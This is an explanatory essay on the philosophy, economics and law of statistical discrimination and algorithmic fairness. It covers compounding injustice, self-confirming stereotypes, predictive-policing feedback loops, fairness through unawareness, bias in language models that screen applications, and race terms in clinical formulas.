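Binns connects the remark with what the philosopher Derek Parfit called *deontic* egalitarianism, which objects to how an inequality came about rather than to the inequality itself. On this view, developers need history, sociology and economics as well as training data to tell whether a disparity is unfair. For example, Black and white defendants in the records of COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants, reoffended at different rates. When base rates differ, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, an imperfect score cannot both mean the same thing for the two groups and have the same error rates in each. Binns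 suggests asking why the base rates differ, but concedes that the answer may not settle which of the two properties to give up.

### The reason not to compound an injustice

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that even people who had no part in an injustice have a reason not to extend it. Her main example is Amy, whose partner has abused her. Abused women are more likely than others to die in the coming year, and those who leave are at especially high risk. A life insurer that sets accurate prices will therefore charge Amy more, so the abuse will cost her money as well as injury. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

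1. A decision-maker compounds an injustice when it takes the injustice, or a direct effect of it, as its reason for acting, and thereby makes the harm to the victim worse.
2. The fact that an action would compound an injustice is a moral reason against that action.
3. Insurers, employers and lenders compound injustice when they disadvantage people for features that those people have because of injustice.
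4. They therefore have a reason not to do so, even if their predictions are accurate and they bear nobody any ill will.

Worsening the effects of an injustice is not enough to compound it. Eidelson discusses Hellman's example of someone who opens a shop near a rival who is struggling after a robbery. The new shop makes the effects of the robbery worse, but its owner compounds the injustice only if she opened it because of the robbery or the rival's resulting weakness.

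Hellman supports the second premise largely by appealing to the reader's intuition that Amy's history should make the insurer hesitate. The third premise is more ambitious. In another of her cases, Aliyah went to a school that the state unjustly underfunded, and an employer turns her down because she lacks skills. Hellman thinks the employer compounds the injustice even if it knows nothing about her school, because it chose its own criteria and is acting on a direct effect of the bad schooling.

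The conclusion is limited because other reasons can outweigh this one. For example, someone can justifiably leave a violent partner even if his violence stems from abuse he suffered.

*Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) traces the idea to a 1969 American court ruling against a seniority system that kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. The court objected that the system carried past discrimination into the present.

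Better data would not always solve the problem. If prejudiced managers underrate women, correcting the ratings makes a hiring model fairer and more accurate. But if women earn less because employers pay them less for comparable work, the income figures are already correct, and a lender with a perfectly accurate model would still penalize women for being underpaid.

### Neutral predictors, costs and weight

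Hellman's reason also applies to traits other than race and sex. In her third case, racial discrimination by employers has left a man named Darnell with a low salary. A lender that wants to avoid penalising him for this replaces income in its model with credit history, health and marital status. But low pay may have damaged his credit record, the stress of discrimination may have damaged his health, and men with low pay are less likely to marry.

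If even income is suspect, the principle seems to condemn current lending practices. Hellman can reply that it gives lenders a reason to weigh rather than a ban. She also wants developers to explicitly design their models to look for predictors that disadvantage these groups less. If such predictors exist, the lender can switch to them with little loss of accuracy. A sharp fall in accuracy would indicate how much the old model depended on the effects of injustice.

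Eidelson thinks the argument fails entirely for neutral predictors. Suppose a state gives prisoners a personality test that measures their tendency to violence, and one prisoner does badly because he was abused as a child. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse. Eidelson sees no special wrong in keeping this man in prison. In his view, the state owes the man what it owes anyone who is equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous.

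Using "abused as a child" as an input may be different, but Eidelson explains the discomfort in other ways. The victim is already badly off, and treating abuse as just another actuarial variable can seem to express acceptance of it. He thinks nothing is left to object to once these concerns and the effect on inequality between groups are set aside. Hellman replied that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions.

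Eidelson's argument is easier to accept in the prisoner's case because releasing him may endanger strangers. Hiring Aliyah for an office job need not put anyone at risk, so it is harder to dismiss the idea that an employer should make some allowance for what her school failed to teach her.

Another complaint is that the wrong party pays, since the insurer did not hurt Amy. Suppose it has 1,000 customers, of whom 20 have suffered abuse, and each of those 20 costs an extra 200 dollars a year in claims. Ignoring abuse when setting prices would cost 4,000 dollars, or only 4 dollars per customer, but a rival that did price by abuse could charge the other 980 customers 4 dollars less. Hellman therefore thinks a law may have to bind all insurers at once, and many American states have passed one. Such a law keeps competitors from undercutting an insurer that ignores abuse, though customers who abused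 nobody still pay. An employer that hires Aliyah has no pool of customers over which to spread any extra cost, and the state that underfunded her school pays none of it.

Hellman also doesn't say how much weight to give this reason. A lender that normally accepts applicants with a default risk of up to 10 per cent might raise the limit to 11 per cent, or to 20, for people whose risk comes from injustice. She allows that the principle may matter only for applicants who fall just short.

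The lender will also rarely know why an applicant is poor. Hellman answers that the lender should act on the best evidence it has, and that the reason is weaker when injustice is less likely to have caused the poverty. So the lender has to estimate how likely the injustice is and how much it would matter.

### Looking at the pattern instead of the past

Eidelson's own objection is that accurate selection reinforces inequalities along lines such as race, however those inequalities arose. He thinks the case for changing them would be just as strong if they had arisen innocently, so the lender would not need to investigate anyone's past.

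This covers cases that Hellman's principle misses. A minimum height for prison guards keeps out many women, but women's shorter average height isn't the result of injustice. Similarly, an employer might use statistics about Black applicants to reject a wealthy woman who recently moved from Africa to the United States. She may have suffered little injustice that the employer could compound, yet Eidelson finds her rejection just as troubling.

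Selecting people by prediction also makes the pattern worse than perfect selection would. An outstanding candidate from a disadvantaged group often has less in common with earlier high performers, so her success is harder to predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related problem that the philosopher Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness." A reliable borrower in a poor neighbourhood may have no way to show that she differs from her neighbours.

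However, under this objection the rejected applicant has no complaint of her own. She is protected because helping her improves the pattern, and someone equally badly off whose success would not improve it gets no protection. The objection also depends on results. Eidelson imagines a bank whose strict criteria exclude most Black mortgage applicants. If looser criteria would lead many new borrowers to default and lose their homes, the pattern might get worse overall, and his argument would then favour the strict criteria.

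In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen objects to assessing justice by group averages, because distributive justice concerns individuals and averages hide differences within groups. Eidelson can agree that only individuals matter, since he claims that a racial pattern harms individuals, partly by discouraging them from acquiring skills. This harm can occur even when the groups start out equal.

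### How a belief about a group can make itself true

Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993) builds on Arrow's model of self-confirming beliefs. In their version, everyone in the same job gets the same pay, but employers decide whom to promote to a better job.

Workers first decide whether to train, which is more costly for some than for others. An employer then sees each worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker has trained. The fewer trained people it expects in a group, the better the result it demands from that group's members. Each worker compares the cost of training with the expected benefit:

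benefit of training = value of promotion × (chance of promotion if trained − chance if untrained)

Employers' belief about what share of a group has trained is self-confirming if it leads them to set a standard at which exactly that share finds training worthwhile. More than one belief can meet this condition, even when the groups are identical.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 100 people, whose training costs are spread evenly from nothing to 10,000 dollars. A promotion is worth 10,000 dollars to the worker. An employer gains 10,000 dollars by promoting a trained worker and loses 30,000 by promoting an untrained one, so it promotes only people who are at least 75 per cent likely to be trained. On the test, trained workers get a clear pass 40 per cent of the time and an unclear result otherwise. Untrained workers get a clear fail 80 per cent of the time and an unclear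 result otherwise.

The groups differ only in what employers expect of them:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share that employers believe has trained | 80% | 40% |
| People with an unclear result | 52, of whom 48 trained (92%) | 36, of whom 24 trained (67%) |
| Do employers promote them? | Yes | No |
| Chance of promotion if trained | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of promotion if untrained | 20% | 0% |
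| Benefit of training | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| People who train | 80 | 40 |
| People promoted | 84 | 16 |

Employers are right about both groups. An unclear result is weaker evidence of training in group B, and a model trained on these records would learn to score members of group B lower. Yet group membership is informative only because employers expect it to be. It would be wrong to conclude that people in group B are less able or less willing to learn.

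A well-meaning employer cannot fix this alone. If it promoted everyone in group B with an unclear result, it would gain 240,000 dollars from the 24 trained workers and lose 360,000 on the 12 untrained ones. Workers do not know which employer they will meet, so one generous employer would hardly affect their decision to train. If all employers did the same, training would be worth 8,000 dollars to members of group B, and 80 of them would train. Employers would gain too, since they now make 680,000 dollars from group A and only 160,000 from group B.

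The tipping point in this example is a belief that half the group has trained. If employers' initial estimate is just above half, they promote people with unclear results and the share who train rises to 80 per cent. If it is just below half, the share falls to 40 per cent.

A government might therefore require employers to promote the same proportion of each group. Coate and Loury show that this can eliminate the stereotype or make it worse. Suppose group B makes up a tenth of the workforce and employers still expect little of it. To keep promoting 84 per cent of group A, they promote 84 per cent of group B as well, including three-quarters of those who clearly fail the test. An untrained member of group B now has an 80 per cent chance of promotion. Training adds only 20 percentage points, worth 2,000 dollars, so only 20 per cent train. Employers then expect even less of the group than before,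 and their expectations are again accurate.

Laboratory results have been more favourable to such policies while they are in force. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, easily reproduced the good outcome but not the bad one, because participants trained more than the theory predicts. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, induced statistical discrimination in a simple labour market and then paid firms a subsidy to hire from the disfavoured group. The subsidies nearly eliminated discrimination, but most of it returned when they ended. These experiments show how people behave in a small artificial market, but they don't measure how much of any real gap between groups arises this way.

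### What fairness models miss when they treat traits as fixed

Most research on algorithmic fairness takes people's traits as given and studies how to sort people fairly. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, contrast this with models like Coate and Loury's, in which people's traits respond to how decision-makers sort them.

The difference can reverse the advice an employer gets. An auditor would find employers' predictions accurate for both groups, but would also see that they promote every trained worker in group A and pass over 24 of the 40 in group B. If she considered promoting people in group B with unclear results and treated the number of trained workers as fixed, she would forecast a fall in profit on that group from 160,000 dollars to 40,000. But if every employer adopted the policy, profit would rise to 680,000 dollars once workers had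 time to respond. She could make the opposite mistake with equal promotion rates, expecting them to help a group when they might give its members even less reason to train.

Patty and Penn also note that such models do not explain why employers expect less of one group in the first place. Past injustice is one possible explanation. If employers openly barred group B from the better job until last year, few of its members had any reason to train, so the low expectation was true when the ban ended and can remain true indefinitely. Hellman's principle clearly covers the workers whom the ban discouraged, but it is less clear that it covers their children, who respond to the standards employers set now. Eidelson's objection covers both generations.

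### A feedback loop in predictive policing

Decisions can also distort the records without changing how anyone behaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that arrests depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. A system that learns from arrests and then directs patrols partly learns from its own past recommendations.

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this with PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, using police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Estimates based on a national survey suggested that drug use was roughly equal across racial groups and spread over much of the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few mostly non-white, low-income areas. In the simulation, PredPol kept sending officers to those areas, and Black residents were subject to targeted policing at about twice the rate of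 white residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find more crimes wherever the program sent them, it predicted even more crime there.

Two years later, Danielle Ensign and colleagues proved in a simplified mathematical model why such a loop can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rates. Crimes that residents report themselves weaken the loop but do not eliminate it. Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for how often the police looked. If officers spend 90 days in one district and find nine crimes, and spend 10 days in another and find one, they have found crimes at the same daily rate in both. A system that compares only the totals will keep sending more police to the first.

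Evidence from real patrols is more reassuring. In 2018 Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues analysed arrests from a randomised trial in Los Angeles, where officers followed PredPol's predictions on some days and human analysts' on others. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two sets of days. However, Brantingham co-founded the company that sells PredPol. More importantly, the trial covered burglary and car theft, which victims usually report, so the records depended less on where officers patrolled than drug records do. The trial also could not detect a bias that the program and the analysts shared.

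Lenders and employers face a related problem because they never learn how the people they reject would have done. If a lender wrongly distrusts a whole group and refuses all its members, it will have no repayment records from that group to show it was wrong.

### Whether smokers have the same complaints

A firm that hires no smokers also has no records of how they would do in the job, so it cannot learn from its own staff whether the rule makes sense. The other objections apply to smoking to varying degrees.

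Lippert-Rasmussen's remark would count against a cigarette maker that turned away smokers for being ill too often, but most employers did nothing to make their applicants smoke. Hellman's principle protects some smokers. If a tobacco company unlawfully aimed its advertising at a fourteen-year-old and she became addicted, an employer that later rejects her for smoking adds to the harm. Someone who started out of curiosity may have suffered no injustice, only bad luck or the result of his own choice. Hellman leaves open whether there is a similar reason not to compound misfortune. Her example is a man seeking parole whose predicted risk is higher because his father and brother are in prison. If their imprisonment should not count against him, many people who became addicted young could make the same argument.

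Eidelson's concern partly applies to smokers, because smokers in the United States are poorer and less educated than average. A widespread rule against them would deepen class inequality. But smoking does not divide families, neighbourhoods and social networks as sharply as race does, so the additional harms he describes are likely to be smaller.

The Coate–Loury model fits smoking worst. Employers' low expectations do not cause smokers' bronchitis, and a rule against hiring smokers gives them a reason to quit, whereas members of group B cannot leave their group. The loop could start only if most good employers refused smokers. Smokers who could not quit would then have less reason to train, which would make smokers less productive, apart from any effect of tobacco.

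## What happens when a sensitive attribute is used, misjudged or left out

The case for using a sensitive attribute depends on how much it improves predictions, which researchers can measure. A generalisation improves predictions only if it is roughly accurate, and many people who generalise never check. Leaving an attribute out also has measurable effects, and doing so sometimes harms the people it was meant to protect.

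### How a false belief cancels the gain

With a test of reliability 0.5, knowing that Ida's group averages 50 and Karl's 60 cut an employer's average squared error from 55.6 to 50. Suppose another employer thinks Ida's group averages only 40. It rates everyone in her group 5 points too low, and its average squared error rises to 62.5, so it would have predicted better by ignoring the groups. In this example, exaggerating the 10-point gap by about 7 points is enough to cancel the gain from knowing the groups.

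People can also lose the gain in accuracy by applying a true generalisation inconsistently. *When Less Is More* (Csaszar, Jue-Rajasingh and Jensen, 2023) shows that small inconsistencies can make predictions that use group membership less accurate than predictions that ignore it. A trained model avoids this problem because it applies the same weights every time. However, it can still learn the wrong weights from biased records, as Pett points out in *Discrimination Isn't Just Unethical, It's Inefficient*.

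### What employers believe

Aigner and Cain assumed that employers know the true averages, and most later research has done the same. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Nearly half tried to distinguish dislike from statistical discrimination, but only seven tested whether the decision-makers' beliefs were true.

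A false belief about a group can look like dislike of it. Suppose two groups of borrowers repay equally often, but a lender refuses one group more often. The lender may wrongly believe that this group repays less often. But an economist who assumes that the lender knows the true rates will conclude that it dislikes the group, since no accurate generalisation could explain the refusals.

Bohren and colleagues ran an online experiment to separate the two explanations. The workers were 589 people from the United States and India, who each answered 50 multiple-choice maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers, who each saw 20 workers' profiles and offered each worker a wage. The profiles gave age, sex, country and details such as a favourite film. An employer who hired someone earned one cent for each correct answer, minus the worker's pay, so wages and scores are on the same scale.

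| | Gap in wage offers (cents) | Gap employers believed in (correct answers) | Actual gap (correct answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men ahead of women | 1.05 | 1.89 | 3.32 |
| Indians ahead of Americans | 2.14 | 2.72 | −0.65 |

Americans got lower wage offers than Indians even though they scored slightly higher on the quiz, by a margin small enough to be chance. The employers' stated beliefs suggest that they mistakenly expected Indians to do better. This is a simpler explanation than a dislike of Americans, which an economist would infer from wages and scores alone. The employers also expected men to do better than women. Among the people who took this quiz, men did, by more than the employers expected.

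The employers then learned the true averages and made offers to ten more workers. The premium for Indians fell by half, to about 1.07 cents. The gap between men and women grew from 1.05 to about 1.7 cents, though this change was only marginally significant. Correcting false beliefs therefore helped Americans and, if anything, hurt women. The researchers did not ask about beliefs again, so they could not confirm that the employers had changed their minds. A maths quiz among online workers is also weak evidence of how accurate beliefs are in an ordinary workplace.

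True information can lead people to false beliefs. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for a job, and a tenth of each group is outstanding. Eight of the ten best candidates will be men, and an employer who hears only that figure may conclude that men are better. *Base Rate Neglect as a Source of Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* reports four experiments with 9,002 participants in which people made this mistake. After seeing the true make-up of the top performers in a mostly male pool, they were less likely to hire women, even when men and women performed equally well. When they could choose which information to see, they disproportionately chose this kind.

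Publishing accurate statistics may also not be enough to correct some employers' beliefs. *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (2022) found that employers' responses to information about the productivity of Black and white workers depended on the employers' implicit biases.

### Whether teaching the theory encourages discrimination

Economics textbooks often present statistical discrimination as a rational response to limited information. The sociologist András Tilcsik suspected that this framing makes stereotyping seem acceptable, and tested the idea on about 2,500 Americans with management experience. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *How we talk about discrimination affects discriminatory behaviours* summarises the experiment. Each participant read one of four texts: an account of statistical discrimination, the same account with critical commentary, an account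 of discrimination from dislike, or an unrelated text. They then answered questions about stereotypes and hired four of ten fictional candidates, knowing only their first names, universities, majors, grades and work experience.

Participants in the control groups hired two men and two women on average. Those who had read about statistical discrimination without the critical commentary hired an average of 1.8 women per team (45 per cent), about a tenth fewer. They also rated stereotypes as more accurate and stereotyping as more acceptable. Adding the commentary weakened all of these effects.

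Learning that employers use group averages is not evidence of what those averages are, so participants had little reason to trust stereotypes more after reading the theory. But they made their choices soon after reading, and no real job was at stake. The experiment does not show how long the effect lasts, or whether an economics course has the same effect on people who later run a hiring department.

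### Why removing an attribute may not remove its influence

An organisation that distrusts generalisations about race or sex may try *fairness through unawareness*, the policy of keeping sensitive attributes out of a model's inputs. Under this policy, two applicants who differ only in the omitted attribute get the same score. But the attribute can still influence the results, because other inputs can act as proxies for it.

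The line fitted to Ida's and Karl's groups gave 5 extra points to anyone in Karl's group. Suppose the employer deletes each recruit's group from its records but keeps their school. One school taught nothing useful for the job, but 90 per cent of Karl's group and 10 per cent of Ida's went there. If the employer fits the line again, everyone from that school gets about 3.8 extra points. Most of Karl's group therefore keep about three-quarters of their bonus, even though the employer no longer records who belongs to the group. The few members of Ida's group who went to the school get the extra points too, and the few members of Karl's group who went elsewhere lose them.

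Pappadà and Pauli distinguish this from a second way in which a group can do worse under a model that ignores group membership. If a higher income helps people to repay and one group earns less, a model that uses income will refuse more of that group, even though income is not standing in for anything else. Without income, the lender would be worse at judging borrowers even within each group, whereas the only useful information the employer would lose by deleting the school is about the group.

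Proxies are also hard to list in advance. Ruf and Detyniecki (2020), in *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness*, imagine a system that proposes starting salaries from CVs at a company that used to underpay women. An applicant's sex could be revealed by their hobbies, by grammatical endings in some languages, or by the age at which they started university in places where only men do military service. They conclude that developers can't remove enough of these clues to guarantee a result free of discrimination.

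### Language models that read applications

Sensitive attributes are harder to leave out when a language model reads whole documents. Removing the name from a CV still leaves the applicant's clubs, colleges and choice of words, which can indicate the same attributes.

In early experiments, researchers often stated the applicant's race outright. In 2024 Donald Bowen and colleagues tested language models on mortgage applications that were identical except for race. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to get the same approval rate. Telling a model to avoid bias largely removed the gap in approvals.

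A year later, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested models from several companies on hiring and found that such instructions failed under more realistic conditions. When they added details such as a company's description of its culture, or a rule that only the top tenth of candidates should get an interview, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent between groups. Whenever there was a difference, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. A college affiliation could be enough to produce the effect, and the models' written reasoning did not reveal it. Suppressing the patterns inside each model that corresponded to race and sex worked better, keeping the differences below 2.5 per cent and largely preserving the models' performance.

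Unlike a lender's credit model, these models were not trained on records of which borrowers repaid or which recruits did well, so there is no reason to assume that their preferences predict either outcome. The two experiments even found racial preferences in opposite directions. An employer that wants to defend such a preference as an accurate generalisation would first have to show that it predicts how well recruits do.

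### Who gains when a model ignores a group

Suppose the employer removes group membership from the data and has no proxy for it. With the best-fitting line, each person's estimate is then 24.4 points plus 0.56 times their test score. Ida and Karl, who both scored 70, now get 63.3, whereas before Ida got 60 and Karl got 65. The new estimates are on average 2.2 points too high for Ida's group and 2.2 points too low for Karl's.

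In simple cases, leaving an attribute out helps the group with the worse record and hurts the group with the better one. This explains findings that otherwise seem to conflict. Women earn less than men, so ignoring sex helps them in a model that predicts high earnings. But they reoffend less and often repay more reliably, so ignoring sex hurts them in a model that predicts crime or default. The Finnish borrower who lost points for being a man would have gained if the lender had ignored sex.

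**Reoffending.** American federal probation officers use a score called the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which does not use the offender's sex. Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp tested it in 2016 on records of 14,310 offenders. The score strongly predicted new arrests for both sexes but overestimated women's risk, according to Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*. Suppose 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men with the same score are arrested again. If officers treat all 200 as having a 40 per cent risk, the women get more supervision than their rearrest rate justifies and the men get less. Adding sex to the score would correct this, but a man would then face stricter supervision than a woman with the same history.

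**Consumer loans.** In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) used a large public data set from a global fintech lender to simulate three legal regimes. Lenders could collect applicants' gender and use it in the model under the first, collect it but not use it as an input under the second, and not collect it under the third. Keeping gender out of the model substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced the lender's profit. Women in the data defaulted less often than men, so a model without gender overestimated their risk. In a later article for the *Harvard Business Review*, the researchers wrote that including gender reduced discrimination by a factor of 2.8. Part of the harm arose during training, because leaving out gender changed which other features the training procedure selected.

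Leaving out sensitive attributes can help one protected group and hurt another. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from an American fintech platform whose models exclude race and gender. The models underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. Black borrowers therefore got better terms than their repayment records supported, and women got worse ones. Adding race and gender would correct both errors, but it would give Black borrowers worse terms than they get now. The platform could add only gender, but it would then need a reason for treating the two attributes differently.

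### When everyone loses

*Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) proves that ignoring group membership can leave both groups and the bank worse off if the same fact means different things in different groups. Suppose the groups are equally large and half of each group changes jobs often. In group A, two-thirds of frequent job changers repay their loans, but only one-third of the others do. In group B it is the other way round. The bank lends only to people with at least a 60 per cent chance of repaying. If it ignores group membership, every applicant appears to have a 50 per cent chance, so it lends to no one. If it takes group membership into account, it can lend to the half of each group with a two-thirds chance.

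If the bank knows each applicant's group, it lends to people in group A who change jobs often and people in group B who do not. Half of each group gets a loan. If it does not know the group, it estimates that every applicant has a 50 per cent chance of repaying, so it lends to nobody.

This example is extreme, and a lender with more inputs could probably still find some good borrowers. The paper also mentions a case in insurance where the gap between men's and women's premiums eventually grew after a move towards ignoring sex. Insurers that stop pricing by sex can give more weight to features such as occupation or type of car, which may divide men and women just as much.

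### Hiding criminal records from employers

When people cannot see one fact about someone, they may rely more on another. Many American states and cities have "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Supporters hoped these laws would especially help Black men, who are more likely to have a record. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested the effect in a 2018 study. Bohren and colleagues list it as one of seven papers that test for inaccurate beliefs.

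Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, some before the laws took effect and some after. They used names to signal race and randomly chose which applicants had a criminal record. Many employers had never asked about records, so the researchers could use those employers as a comparison group to account for other changes in the job market.

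Where employers asked about criminal records, applicants without one were 63 per cent more likely to get a call back. White applicants to these employers got 7 per cent more calls than similar Black applicants before the law removed the question, and 43 per cent more afterwards. White applicants with a record tended to gain because employers now assumed they had none, while Black applicants without a record tended to lose because they could no longer show that they had none.

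Agan and Starr think employers acted on an overestimate of how much conviction rates differ by race. If so, this was inaccurate statistical discrimination, and it grew because the law removed the individual information that would have corrected it. The study counted callbacks, not hires, and employers could still see names. Hiding names as well as records would have left employers less to guess from, although an address or a school could still have suggested an applicant's race.

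### Race terms in clinical formulas

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood partly from the level of creatinine, a waste product. An American formula from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. This could delay treatment, because in the United States a patient can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 got 20.9, which was too high to qualify.

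In 2021 Lesley Inker and colleagues compared several formulas with direct measurements of kidney function. The old formula, which included race, gave results that were typically 3.7 units too high for Black patients and 0.5 units too high for everyone else. When the researchers deleted the race term, the results for Black patients were 7.1 units too low. They then fitted a new formula without race, and its results were 3.6 units too low for Black patients and 3.9 units too high for everyone else. With every formula, at least 85 per cent of estimates were within 30 per cent of the measured value.

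The new formula therefore moved errors from one group to another with little loss of overall accuracy. In 2023 the American transplant network told hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whose listing the old formula had delayed. By March 2024 more than 14,300 of them had been credited with an average of two more years. Other patients on the list fell behind them, and some non-Black patients with early kidney disease may now get a diagnosis later. Whether this exchange is fair depends partly on which error does more harm, and a patient who joins the list too late may die before getting a transplant.

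Leaving out race can also change how much money people receive. In 2024, James Diao and colleagues compared formulas for lung function with and without race. Both kinds predicted symptoms and deaths about equally well, but switching to the version without race could raise yearly disability payments to Black veterans by more than $1 billion and reduce payments to white veterans by about half a billion.

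### The case for unawareness

These medical examples show that removing an attribute can change many decisions while reducing accuracy only slightly. Höltgen and Oliver (2025) argue in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* that this is common. They measure fairness by *disparate impact*, which here means the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions.

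Their argument starts from how *logistic regression*, a standard model, treats group membership. The model adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability, so belonging to a group shifts every member's total by the same amount. This shift changes the probability much more in the middle of the scale than near the ends, where it has little effect. A shift that takes one person from 90 to 95 per cent takes another from 50 to 68 per cent. If the cut-off is 50 per cent, many people in the disadvantaged group fail although people with the same record in the other group pass.

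Changing these decisions adds few errors because the model is least certain about people near the cut-off. Suppose 51 of 100 such people have the outcome. A model that predicts the outcome for all of them makes 49 errors, and a model that predicts it for none makes 51. Switching from the first model to the second changes all 100 predictions but adds only two errors. Höltgen and Oliver prove general limits on how far two models with similar accuracy can disagree. Researchers call the existence of many such models *model multiplicity*.

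An example using census data from New York shows the effect of leaving out sex. One model predicted whether a person earned at least 50,000 dollars from education and sex, and the other used education alone. The first predicted high earnings for men with at least an associate's degree, which usually takes two years, but only for women with at least a master's degree. That meant 47.7 per cent of men and 21.2 per cent of women. The second used the same education threshold for everyone. It predicted high earnings for more women (44.9 per cent) than men (38.9 per cent) because the women were better educated. Accuracy fell only from 70.0 to 69.9 per cent.

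The pattern held in fuller models. Höltgen and Oliver trained two types of model on American income and employment data (1.4 to 3.2 million records per comparison) and on records of 69,372 Swiss jobseekers. Leaving out sex, race or citizenship never reduced accuracy by as much as 1 per cent, and sometimes increased it. Leaving them out also reduced disparate impact by 15 to 80 per cent; for race in the American data, the reduction was around 20 per cent.

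They also used the Swiss records to approximate a disputed Austrian system that predicts jobseekers' chances of finding work. The Austrian model gives women a lower score and reduces it further if they care for someone, which it does not do for men. It denies the most expensive training to people with the worst prospects, who include 5 per cent of women and 3 per cent of men. Its defenders say it reflects people's real chances in the labour market.

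The Swiss version shows how much that answer depends on the choice of model. *Boosted trees* combine many small decision rules, and the last column gives the chance that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it:

| Model | Men denied training | Women denied training | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with gender | 1.6% | 2.2% | 68.0% |
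| Logistic regression without gender | 1.7% | 2.0% | 68.0% |
| Boosted trees with gender | 3.9% | 8.3% | 70.0% |
| Boosted trees without gender | 4.5% | 6.1% | 69.7% |

Removing gender from the boosted-tree model would mean that about 22 fewer of every 1,000 women and about 6 more of every 1,000 men are denied training. If two models are almost equally accurate, an official cannot defend the harsher one just by saying that it reflects reality.

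The results still fit the pattern in the lending and reoffending studies. In these data, women, Black people and foreign citizens had the worse record, so ignoring the attribute usually moved predictions in their favour. Equal rates are also only one measure of fairness. In the New York example, the model without sex slightly overestimated women's chances at the cut-off, as the new kidney formula overestimates the kidney function of non-Black patients. Höltgen and Oliver advise developers to build models with and without a protected attribute and to justify any use of it, but they do not recommend removing attributes by default.

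Developers also cannot count on finding a fairer model that has no drawbacks. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues doubt that choosing among equally good models will deliver the fairness that its supporters promise. An organisation with a fixed number of loans or training places also cannot help one applicant by switching models without turning away another, even if the new model is just as accurate.

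### Using an attribute to check or correct a model

A lender can keep sex out of its credit model and still record each borrower's sex. Suppose the model predicts that 8 per cent of the women it accepts will default, but only 5 per cent do. Anyone who can match the predictions and repayments with the borrowers' sex can see that the model overestimates women's risk. If the lender never recorded sex, nobody can detect the error, and women will keep paying too much.

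*Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2020) describes how hard it can be to compensate victims of discrimination when lenders don't record borrowers' race. In 2013 two American agencies found that the car lender Ally Financial had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. The regulator had no list of these borrowers, so when it distributed money from an 80-million-dollar settlement, it estimated race from surnames and addresses, and some white borrowers received cheques by mistake. Mortgage lenders, by contrast, had to record applicants' race and sex, which allowed regulators and community groups to examine their decisions.

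Some people worry that lenders will use such records to discriminate. The Federal Reserve gave this reason in 2003 when it declined to let other consumer lenders collect the data freely. Banks had also warned that the questions might put off minority applicants. Supporters of collection replied that mortgage lending had not become more discriminatory. Bogen and colleagues add that mortgage lending to minority communities rose after the data became available, but they say it is hard to know whether the data caused the increase. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest restricting access so that auditors could see applicants' race but loan officers could not.

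The same records can also help correct a model. In the simulation by Kelley and colleagues, lenders that could collect gender but not use it as an input could still reduce discrimination by balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data, or by taking gender into account when choosing the model's settings. These methods led to varying losses of accuracy and profit. Estimating each applicant's gender reduced discrimination further, with almost no loss of accuracy.

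Some corrections bring the sensitive attribute back into the decision. If a lender sets a different cut-off for women, it has to know each applicant's sex when it decides. A man and a woman with the same score can then get different decisions because of their sex, even though the model didn't use sex to calculate the score. To balance its training data, a lender needs to know only the sex of past borrowers, and it can score new applicants without knowing theirs.

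## How discrimination law treats accurate generalisations

Discrimination law allows some accurate generalisations and forbids others, depending largely on the trait used. Legislatures list *protected characteristics*, such as race, sex and religion, and for most of them an accurate generalisation does not justify treating someone worse. Employers and lenders may mostly generalise from other traits, unless a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group much more than others. For example, a bank may refuse loans to people with short credit histories but not to people of a certain race, even if both groups default equally often.

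### Direct and indirect discrimination

*Direct discrimination* is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic. *Indirect discrimination* is the use of a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. It is unlawful unless the decision-maker can justify the rule. American lawyers call the corresponding ideas *disparate treatment* and *disparate impact*.

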